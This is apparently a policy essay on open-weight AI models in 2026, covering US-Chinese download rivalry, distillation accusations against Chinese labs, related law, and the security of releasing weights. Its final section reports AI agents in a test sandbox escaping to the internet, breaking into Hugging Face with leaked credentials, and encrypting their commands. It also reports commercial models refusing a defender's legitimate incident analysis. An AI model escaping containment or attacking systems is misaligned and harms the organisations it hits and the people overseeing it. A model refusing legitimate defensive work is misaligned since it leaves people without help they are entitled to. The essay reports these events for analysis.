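Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads, about 82% of the Chinese total, and many of these were for models small enough to run on a laptop. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three-quarters of all the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked. Very large models like K3 matter more on marketplaces, where DeepSeek led in January with 31% of open-model tokens.

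*Economies of Open Intelligence*, which covers many kinds of AI model besides language models, gives China a smaller lead. It attributes 44.2% of downloads to China and 27.9% to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*.

Download counts do not show how much each copy is used, and automated tests that fetch the same small model every night inflate them. Lambert and Brand leave out other download sites, such as China's ModelScope, and their OpenRouter data cover only the ten most-used open models each month. They sort models by where the developer is headquartered, so the figures don't show where the users are. Much of the total for Chinese models could come from users in China, who would be unaffected by anything Washington did.

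The companies themselves provide better evidence about American users. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that businesses were already switching from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3 appeared.

Lambert and Brand also devised a measure that makes it easier to compare new models with old ones and large models with small ones:

relative adoption = a model's downloads / downloads of the tenth-placed model of similar size at the same age

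A score above 1 means that a model is doing better than the tenth-placed model did at the same point after release. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week, while DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1. Some Chinese models did just as well, including GLM-5, which scored 20 after a month. Users do not seem to have a fixed preference for Chinese models, and a good American release can still attract them.

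### Would American developers publish less?

China took the lead in open models while American developers were free to publish whatever they liked. The ATOM Project wrote in November 2025 that each country had about 20 labs releasing good open models, but that many American labs published smaller models under stricter licences. According to Hugging Face (2026), Nvidia has been the most active big technology company on its platform, yet Lambert and Brand counted only 31 million downloads of Nvidia's models between August 2025 and March 2026. Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August, after the release of Llama 4.

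This history weakens the first step of the companies' argument, because American developers lost ground for commercial and technical reasons. But it supports the next step, because users switched to Chinese open models within months when American ones fell behind, and they would probably do so again if a law held American models back.

A short delay in publishing weights would probably not have that effect. The French developer Mistral launched its Large 4 model on 6 October and planned to hold back the weights for about three weeks while developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities tested it (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Mistral used the time to train the model further, raising its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%. Moonshot also waited 11 days before publishing the weights for K3 and about 12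 days for K3.1 Pro.

A six-month delay would be much more harmful. If open models are three to five months behind the frontier, a new American model held back for six months would be outdated by its release, and a Chinese developer could have published a better one by then.

### American and European releases since the letter

Mistral trained Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in its own European data centres. It released the weights in late October and called Large 4 the best open model for coding. Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 40% for GLM-5.3, but Mistral's comparison left out K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not out yet. Mistral's claim did not hold for long. In Amazon's later results on the same test, K3.1 Pro scored 63.3% and Large 4 scored 30.1%.

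Ergo is the strongest American open model so far. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), and costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Amazon's cloud service. That is half K3.1 Pro's input price and less than a third of its output price. The saving on a finished task is much smaller, perhaps because Ergo uses more tokens for the same work. Amazon reports an average cost per coding task of $1.41 for Ergo and $1.58 for K3.1 Pro.

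Amazon is marketing Ergo to businesses that want an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Ergo's licence has the same $20 million threshold for hosting companies as the licence for Moonshot's K3. A cloud company that switched from K3 to Ergo to avoid depending on Moonshot would have to negotiate with Amazon, a direct competitor.

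Amazon's results also cover three other American open models: Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, and Muse Spark Open, a version of Meta's closed Muse Spark. Inkling 2 Small came closest to Ergo on Amazon's private coding tasks, with a score of 51.3. Muse Spark Open scored 28.1, and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 4.1.

Large American companies made these releases despite the threat of restrictions. Talk of limits on Chinese models may have encouraged some of these companies by giving buyers a reason to want an American option, though there is no evidence that Amazon built Ergo for this reason. Rules aimed at American models would discourage companies from publishing.

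### Do tools, standards and chip sales follow?

Ngor Luong, an analyst at a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in *Two Loops* (2026). Cheap open models attract users around the world, their use helps developers improve the models, and the improved models attract more users. By March 2026, people had built more than 100,000 derived models from Qwen.

So far, these loops have not kept any company in the lead for long. European models, almost all of them Mistral's, were the basis for 58% of new derived models in January 2024 and 4% two years later. Meta led next, and then Alibaba. If being the most popular starting point locked developers in, Mistral or Meta should have kept more of them.

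Chinese and American developers also largely share the same tools. Moonshot wrote code to help K3 run efficiently on vLLM, one of the most popular programs for running open models, and contributed that code to the project. Ergo runs on vLLM too. Ideas about model design spread just as easily. K3's method of handling long texts builds on academic work from 2024, and Lambert notes that recent models from Alibaba, Nvidia and the American research institute Ai2 use related designs. A Chinese lead in open models would give Chinese developers more influence over such tools, but Americans could still use them.

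Popular Chinese models can increase sales of American chips. Nvidia's model catalogue lists the Chinese model K3 as running on its Blackwell chips, so an American or European company that hosts K3 may well buy them. Amazon has tuned the American model Ergo for its own chips, so Nvidia could earn more from a customer who chooses K3 than from one who chooses Ergo.

That could change if Chinese developers began to design their models mainly for Chinese chips. Moonshot chose number formats for K3 that suit many kinds of hardware, and tested how well the model writes efficient code for an Nvidia chip and for another vendor's. If AI makes it easy to adapt software to new chips, customers' existing code will protect Nvidia less from competitors. This would happen whether or not Washington restricted open models, though wide use of Chinese models abroad could speed it up.

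### Public computing power and training data

Granting the letter's requests for computing power and shared training assets would directly help American open models. The federal government already had a similar programme, the National AI Research Resource pilot, which the National Science Foundation started in 2024 to give researchers computing time, data and tools. It is unclear whether Washington has added anything in response to the letter. The requests were so general that officials could say they had agreed to them after even a modest increase.

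Mistral's model gives an idea of the cost. Mistral used 4,000 Nvidia chips for about two months:

4,000 chips × 24 hours × 60 days = 5.76 million chip-hours

At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, that comes to about $23 million. This excludes staff, data and failed experiments, which could cost several times as much, but it is still far less than the $10 billion public data centre that Dean Ball described. A government could pay for a few open models of this size each year without taking over the industry, though they might not match frontier models.

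The companies also asked for "evaluation frameworks", meaning shared ways to test models. Governments already do some of this testing, as the joint assessment of K3 shows. Lambert wants a crash programme to greatly expand the state's ability to measure what models can do, because developers have reasons to exaggerate their own models' abilities and competitors have reasons to exaggerate the risks.

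### China's promise of openness

The week K3 launched, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China would support open-source AI and its spread around the world. Lambert knew of no earlier public statement on open-source AI by a senior Chinese leader. Beijing's city government also promoted K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*.

Lambert thinks Chinese labs originally published their models because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from companies around San Francisco. Lambert argues that most of the labs mainly want to build the best AI they can, much like OpenAI and Anthropic. Xi's speech makes it politically easier for them to keep publishing, but they still have commercial reasons to stop as they catch up.

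Beijing was also reportedly considering its own export limits on AI models. Such limits would be hard to reconcile with Xi's speech, but governments often support openness until a technology becomes valuable enough to protect. If Beijing imposed them, foreign users would keep the weights they had already downloaded but lose access to later versions.

The possibility that China could ban exports of its AI models is a good argument for the letter's position on American models, because a country with strong open developers of its own could absorb the loss of Chinese ones. It is a weaker argument for not restricting American use of Chinese models, because the more American companies rely on those models, the more a ban would hurt.

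### Whether open models decide the contest

Some critics of the letter's position think using Chinese models is itself dangerous. When CAISI tested DeepSeek models in 2025, it found security weaknesses and censorship that it said could put developers, consumers and national security at risk. The problems vary by model. In a later assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 seemed better than other Chinese open models at resisting agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that take over an AI agent. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has considered restricting Chinese models, but the findings are specific enough for others to check.

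A company can reduce these risks by testing a Chinese model, running it on its own machines and fine-tuning it, but it will still depend on the Chinese developer for the next version. American models have some of the same drawbacks. The Rundown AI points out that American origin does not guarantee security or uninterrupted access. In June, export controls took an American developer's models offline, and American businesses lost access to them.

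Dario Amodei warned that the Chinese model that matters most for military power or surveillance may never become public. If so, Washington can learn little about the danger from the popularity of open models. Moonshot gave this view some support in October, when it removed hacking data before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A Chinese developer can evidently publish a model that is weaker in a sensitive area than the one it could have built, so tests of public models may understate what China can do.

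The companies would answer that leadership also depends on how widely businesses use AI. Both views can be true, since a country could have the most popular open models and the weaker army, or the reverse. The letter deals almost entirely with economic competition.

Amodei and others also think chips matter more than rules about weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of K3's launch because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. A company that cannot serve its own customers has a good reason to let others host its model. On this view, Chinese openness is partly a result of the chip shortage, and American chip controls limit how much Chinese developers can earn even from excellent models.

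Moonshot built K3 despite the shortage. Lambert reports that Chinese labs have far less computing power than American ones, and that researchers at Moonshot were shocked to hear how much a single OpenAI researcher might use. Chinese labs have compensated partly by using a larger share of their chips for training, since they had fewer customers to serve, and partly through better methods. Moonshot says its methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2, though American labs have also become more efficient. Lambert has also heard that some Chinese labs get chips by evading export controls.

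An article in Just Security questions whether the United States can still protect its lead by controlling access to key technologies such as advanced chips. Moonshot's K3 model provides some evidence for both sides. Chip controls left Moonshot unable to meet demand, but K3 still came within a few months of the frontier, and anyone with enough American chips could then run the model in Moonshot's place.

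## When training on another model's outputs is legitimate

The White House says distillation, or training on another model's outputs, helped Moonshot build Kimi K3 despite its shortage of chips. In the letter Nvidia published, the companies warn policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation. Distillation is a common technique as well as the method behind the alleged theft, so any rule has to distinguish legitimate uses from misappropriation that looks the same technically.

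### How a student model learns from a teacher

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. In the classical form of distillation, a developer runs a large model (the teacher) and a smaller one (the student) on the same text, and adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities match the teacher's. Developers usually measure the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

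divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The divergence is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability.

Suppose the text so far is "Take the tablet with" and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Teacher (p) | Student (q) | p × ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 |
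| food | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 |
| milk | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0851 |

The divergence is about 0.085 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Training reduces it by raising the student's internal score for "water" in proportion to the gap of 0.2 and lowering the scores for "food" and "milk" in proportion to their gaps of 0.1 each. If the scores change by exactly those amounts, the student's probabilities become roughly 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17, and the divergence falls to 0.036. Real training repeats such steps over enormous amounts of text, with many thousands of possible tokens at each position.

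Customers of a closed model normally see only its written answers. Here, an answer of "water" doesn't show that the teacher gives "food" twice the probability of "milk". An outsider can still distil the model by sending it many prompts, saving the answers and training the student to give those answers a high probability. If the outsider asked the same question 1,000 times, about 700 of the answers would be "water", 200 "food" and 100 "milk", and training on them would bring the student close to the teacher's probabilities. Training on written answers therefore aims at the same result as training on the probabilities themselves, but needs far more examples.

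A student model can learn more from a worked solution to a mathematics problem than from the bare answer, because it can use the steps on other problems. Most of the disputes of 2026 are about such written-out reasoning steps, which closed developers usually hide or summarise.

The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at a task, and training then makes well-graded attempts more likely. Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models shows how much feedback on a student's own attempts can help. A small model scored 55.0% on a mathematics competition after training on a stronger model's answers, and 74.4% after training on its own attempts with the stronger model's corrections. Alibaba owned both models, so it could use the teacher's full probabilities. A customer of a hosted service would have only grades and comments to work with.

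None of these methods copies the teacher's weights, design or training data. The student learns to behave like the teacher on tasks like those in the examples, and may copy the teacher's mistakes. A small student may be unable to learn everything a large teacher can do. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student.

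### Ordinary uses

Developers mostly distil their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and says frontier labs routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models for customers.

Others distil open models with permission. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the September accusations, explains that DeepSeek used its R1 model to generate training data for smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and that DeepSeek's terms let other developers distil R1. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, to generate some of its early training data.

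The companies also mention evaluation and validation. A developer can have a strong model grade thousands of a weaker model's answers much faster than people could. The weaker model learns nothing if the grades only go into a test report, but training it on the answers with the best grades distills the grader's judgement. A contract that allowed testing but banned training would be hard to enforce because the strong model's supplier would see identical requests in both cases.

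### The accusations of 2026

Complaints about Chinese developers go back at least to 2024, when Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser and later a defender of open models, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

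On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. An exchange is one request and its answer. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In an April memo, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned federal agencies about Chinese distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

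Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba on 10 June. It alleged 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a news report on the Euronext stock exchange's website.

Anthropic published much larger numbers in September. The table gives its minimum counts for each developer, with a daily average worked out from them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
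|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The figures for Alibaba overlap with those in the June letter, so adding the two together would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of secretly running a service that resells access to American models.

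Two days before Anthropic's September report, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory naming six Chinese companies, including Moonshot. In the advisory, which The Next Web summarises in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies wrote that Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and OpenAI's GPT models since mid-2025. They believed the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not say it had ordered them.

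### The case against Kimi K3

Kratsios made the most specific accusation on 22 July, two days before the letter. He said Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 and had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how the government knew. According to Huxiu, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken a day earlier of finding "watermarks" of American models in several Chinese ones, but he did not publish them. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers outside the government objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

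On 21 July, before Kratsios's post, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot AI's enterprise business, denied rumours that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to original design. After the post, Randy Xia, a Moonshot team member, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness world record, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a short item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

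Xia's reply is a strong argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, since nobody trains a model as large as K3 in two weeks. It is a weaker argument against the claim that Moonshot used them at the end of training, because a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model in days. The dates are also doubtful. Fable appears to have been one of the two Anthropic models that the government forced off the market in June, so some people could have used it before 1 July. Xia also did not address earlier American models, which Moonshot could have been distilling for a year.

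Anthropic's September report supports the broader charge of distillation better than Kratsios's specific charge that Moonshot used Fable. It describes extensive distillation by Moonshot, but says the campaigns Anthropic found targeted Claude Opus, an older and less capable line than Fable. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up and switched to other models. Moonshot may have used Fable without Anthropic noticing, or officials may have had other evidence, but neither Anthropic nor the officials have publicly shown that Moonshot used Fable.

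Anthropic has explained its methods only in outline. It says it linked accounts to companies through IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. In February it said some of this information matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check these links without the underlying records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The advisory makes the accusations more credible, though the three agencies may have relied partly on data from Anthropic and its American competitors. 林 reports that Moonshot declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the September report.

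In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that distillation was common in both countries. The second claim is true, but it does not address an accusation about fake accounts.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot went beyond distillation by secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. It says this involved almost 300,000 requests and 5,380 fraudulent accounts over one ten-day period. Some requests contained company code and working passwords, and Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers that another company would receive them. If the allegation is true, some people unknowingly judged Kimi by Claude's answers. Since 27 July, testers have been able to avoid that problem by downloading K3 and running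 it themselves.

### How much distillation can explain

A rough calculation shows how small the distilled data may have been beside the rest of K3's training data. If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of useful text, the total would be

23 million × 2,000 = 46 billion tokens

Huang said that a new training method makes 20 trillion tokens of data as effective as 40 trillion. If K3 trained on 20 trillion tokens, the exchanges would make up about 0.2% of them. At 20,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for long coding tasks, they would make up about 2%. Some of the exchanges also came too late to help K3, because Anthropic's count runs to the end of July.

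A small share of the data can still have a large effect. Developers use most training text to teach a model general language and knowledge, then use much smaller sets of examples to teach it to reason, write code and use tools. Claude's answers would be most useful at that later stage. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains in these skills from fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected, but does not say how large.

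In their September advisory, the American agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. They add that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training costs excludes the data it got this way. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of Kimi's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources. Dean Ball, the OpenAI strategist who attacked open weights for slowing progress, also conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance. His view is somewhat more credible because the opposite conclusion would have suited both his argument and his employer.

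In July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more limited claim than the agencies, writing that distillation can bring China within a few months of the United States but not level with it. His claim fits the estimate that K3 was three to five months behind, but good engineering by a company with fewer chips would also fit that estimate. In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Fable on one coding test, which would be hard to achieve by imitation alone. Grading could explain the result, because a student model that practises on its own graded attempts can learn to do things its teacher cannot.

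Measuring the effect directly would require training the same model with and without the American models' outputs. Moonshot could do that for K3, but it has no reason to publish the result. Based on the available evidence, distillation probably helped but is unlikely to account for most of K3's performance.

### Where the companies draw the line

The companies contrast distillation with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". This phrase leaves the definition to the law, which is unsettled on this question. It also combines how someone obtains outputs with what they do with them. For example, using a stolen password to access a model is unlawful even if the outputs are never used for training.

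Kratsios drew a different line, praising distillation that makes "smaller, more efficient models" and condemning distillation that is large-scale, covert and aimed at stealing American technology. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let Washington act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open models. Anthropic similarly defines illicit distillation as an industrial-scale, covert campaign to copy a model's abilities without permission.

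These definitions clearly allow a developer to shrink its own model and rule out a company running thousands of accounts on stolen payment cards. A harder case is a university team that pays for a closed model under its own name, collects 50,000 answers and uses them to train an open model, against the supplier's terms. The team lacks permission, but it is working openly and on a small scale, so Kratsios's and Anthropic's definitions would probably not cover it. The letter's definition might, depending on whether breaking a contract counts as "unlawful".

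Jensen Huang, whose company signed the letter, was clearer in an interview two days before it came out. He called distillation fundamental to intelligence but said that anyone who broke a contract or violated privacy should be held accountable, according to Huxiu and 林. By that standard, the university team would be in the wrong.

Writing in Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan made the sharpest criticism of the passage. Wang argued that the companies define distillation broadly enough to cover almost any learning from existing technology, while the actual dispute is about tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Fraud, in Wang's view, is not part of any engineering tradition. Wang also asked who would decide which distillation is legitimate, and noted that Bessent had not set a standard either. TechRadar, too, found the letter vague enough to read in several ways, including as a comment on Moonshot or as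 unrelated to it.

Wang is a little hard on the companies, since they do say that unlawful extraction is a legitimate concern. But they could have named fake accounts and stolen passwords as examples without weakening their case. Their vagueness may explain why Amodei could endorse their remedy while accusing one of the best-known open-model developers of theft.

### Which laws might apply

The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), concluded that none of the legal theories it considered fits distillation cleanly, though contract is usually the strongest. The position is similar under American law.

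Closed developers' terms of service generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that the September advisory also treats the practice as a breach of terms. A developer can close the account and sue, but it would have to prove its losses and might struggle to collect damages from a company in China. Mishcon de Reya points out that terms also do not bind people who never agreed to them. SenseTime may be in that position if it bought its records from a reseller.

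Copyright law may also limit what contracts can forbid. In 2024 a federal court in California rejected the social network X's contract claim over bulk copying of public posts, because X was trying to use its terms to control material that copyright law did not let it control. AI developers could reply that their models' answers are not public, since customers need an account to get them.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids acquiring that information by improper means, including misrepresentation, but expressly allows reverse engineering. A developer that sells a model's answers to millions of customers can hardly claim that those answers are secret. It has a better claim over model reasoning that it deliberately hides, especially against someone who lied to get an account.

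The number of outputs collected may matter too. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court considered a company that had used software to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that taking so many could amount to stealing the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. An AI developer could argue that millions of answers reveal its model in the same way. A court might not agree, because a model trained on another's answers only approximates it, while enough quotes reproduce part of a database exactly.

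The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to use a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains on a model's answers is therefore probably safe under this law, but someone who uses a stolen access key is not. A company that returns under a false name after a ban is also at risk, since an appeals court ruled against the startup Power Ventures in 2016 for continuing to access Facebook after being told to stop.

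Copyright is the weakest basis for a claim. American copyright requires a human author, so text that a model wrote by itself generally has no protection. Copyright also does not cover skills or methods, which are what a distiller wants. Training the student produces new weights rather than copying the teacher's.

Under these laws, the way some developers allegedly gained access to models in 2026 is much more clearly illegal than the training itself. Using stolen cards and keys is illegal whatever the thief does with the answers. The alleged forwarding of private conversations may break privacy laws, as Anthropic argues, but the victims would be the users whose data it exposed. An honest customer who trains a rival model has probably only broken a contract, and a company that buys records from a reseller may not have done even that. According to Osmonbekov (2026) in Fortune, the export controls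 in force in June also did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, which is one reason officials began to look at sanctions and new bills.

### What developers took from authors

Many people find it hard to sympathise with the closed developers, who trained their models on other people's writing without asking. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's February complaint alongside the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Mishcon de Reya writes that an industry that took others' inputs without permission has more to explain when it objects to others taking its outputs.

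Anthropic could answer that authors and AI developers are in different positions. A customer who opens an account agrees to its terms, while a reader who buys a book usually signs nothing. Anthropic also complains mainly of fake identities and stolen payment details, which have no equivalent in reading a book. The comparison helps Anthropic less on piracy, because downloading a book from a pirate library also gets material without paying the seller.

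In the authors' case, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. The same reasoning would let a developer train on another model's outputs unless it obtained them by fraud. The companies seem to mean something close to this in their letter. Apart from whatever protection their contracts provide, closed developers would then have little defense against a rival that pays full price and trains on the answers.

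AI developers' hypocrisy weakens their moral case for a broad rule against training on another model's outputs. If learning from a novel without the author's consent is legitimate, they need to explain why learning from a chatbot without its owner's consent is theft. The hypocrisy does not settle the legal question, since a court would not excuse the theft of access keys just because their owner had once pirated books.

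### What developers can do themselves

Closed developers can act against distillation without waiting for a court. By autumn 2026 Anthropic was using software to look for unusual patterns of requests and for groups of connected accounts. When it can trace a group to one organisation, it acts against all the accounts, because a distiller can easily replace a single one. It can require customers it suspects to prove their identity. It also shows summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training. In its newer models, it has made the hidden reasoning harder to recover.

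These measures make distillation harder but don't stop it. Anthropic reports that Alibaba moved to a second set of accounts after losing the first. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills when the safeguards got in the way, but then turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model. A developer therefore has to protect every model it still sells, and so do its competitors. Developers also can't take back answers that someone has already saved.

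Defenses against distillation can also hurt honest customers. Researchers who want to study how a model reaches its answers learn less from a summary of its reasoning, and a small company may lose access while it proves who it is. The three American agencies went further in their September advisory and suggested that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A hospital or an engineering firm could act on such an answer, which might do much more harm than closing its account by mistake.

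Developers of open-weight models cannot use any of these defences once the weights are out. Anyone can run K3 on private machines, read its full probabilities and train a student on them, as in classical distillation, without Moonshot's knowledge. Moonshot's only protection is the licence. Companies that publish their models therefore lose little protection by tolerating distillation, but OpenAI, which signed after the letter came out, has closed models to protect.

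## What releasing weights does to security

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up its defences against distillation and most of its ways to prevent misuse. The companies behind the letter concede this, but argue that defenders need comparable models and that openness can make AI safer, as they believe it made software safer.

### What changes on release

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse harmful requests, runs separate filters over requests and answers, and watches for suspicious accounts. If all of that fails, it can withdraw the model. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with a download. Training builds the refusals into the weights, but further training can remove them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes that releasing the weights of a model with strong hacking skills creates "a persistent and irreversible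 risk of misuse".

A licence that forbids misuse does little to stop it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. The paper adds that users can weaken safeguards by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could make it more willing to answer dangerous questions, and standard tests might not reveal the change.

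Releasing weights also helps outside researchers, who can test a model without asking permission, examine its internal calculations, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. The developer of a closed model can change it between tests or close a researcher's account. Organisations can also use an open-weight model on material that must stay on their premises, such as the classified and legally privileged documents that Mishcon de Reya mentions.

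### Marginal risk

People who want to do harm already have search engines, textbooks and older models. The relevant measure for a new release is therefore its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what is already available:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack in a given year is 3% with the models people can already download, and 3.2% after one more release. The marginal risk of that release is 0.2 percentage points. The marginal risk would be negative if the new model helped defenders enough to bring the chance below 3%.

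How much releasing a model's weights increases security risk depends on what help counts as already available to attackers. An attacker may be able to get similar help from a closed model by disguising the request, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

Marginal risk also has a weakness as a standard for decisions, because many small increases can add up to a large one. If ten developers in turn each add 0.2 percentage points, the chance of an attack rises from 3% to 5%, yet each developer can truthfully say its own release hardly mattered. Özcan and colleagues object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that a developer who compares its model with whatever else is on the market is using "a moving target".

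### The attack on Hugging Face

An attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open models and signed the letter, tested the companies' claim about defenders in practice in the same month as the letter.

In spring 2026 OpenAI was training and testing AI agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents could fetch software through an internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, in May agents that were stuck on their tasks began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory. One agent asked any other that found a missing file to upload it. In late June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory and it went down. OpenAI took it offline, closed the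 gap the agents had used and restarted the tests on 7 July.

The next day, agents found another unknown flaw and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to ExploitGym and set out to steal them. They used login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its data-processing workers, gain administrator control of a group of its machines and download four private code repositories.

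Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). One of the Hugging Face report's writers noticed that whenever an agent issued a destructive cloud command, it used a mode that only simulates the result, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

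An unreleased research model caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol contributed. OpenAI (2026) had reduced both models' refusals and left off its usual filters to measure everything the models could do.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its monitoring, which uses language models to pick out serious warnings. The company removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. To find out exactly what the intruder had done, it then needed to have an AI model analyse thousands of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried leading models through commercial services, whose filters blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini reports that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work.

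The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company. GLM-5.2 also helped decipher most of the commands the agents had encrypted.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it was affected, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). On 19 July OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack, and realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, three days before the letter came out.

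### What one incident can show

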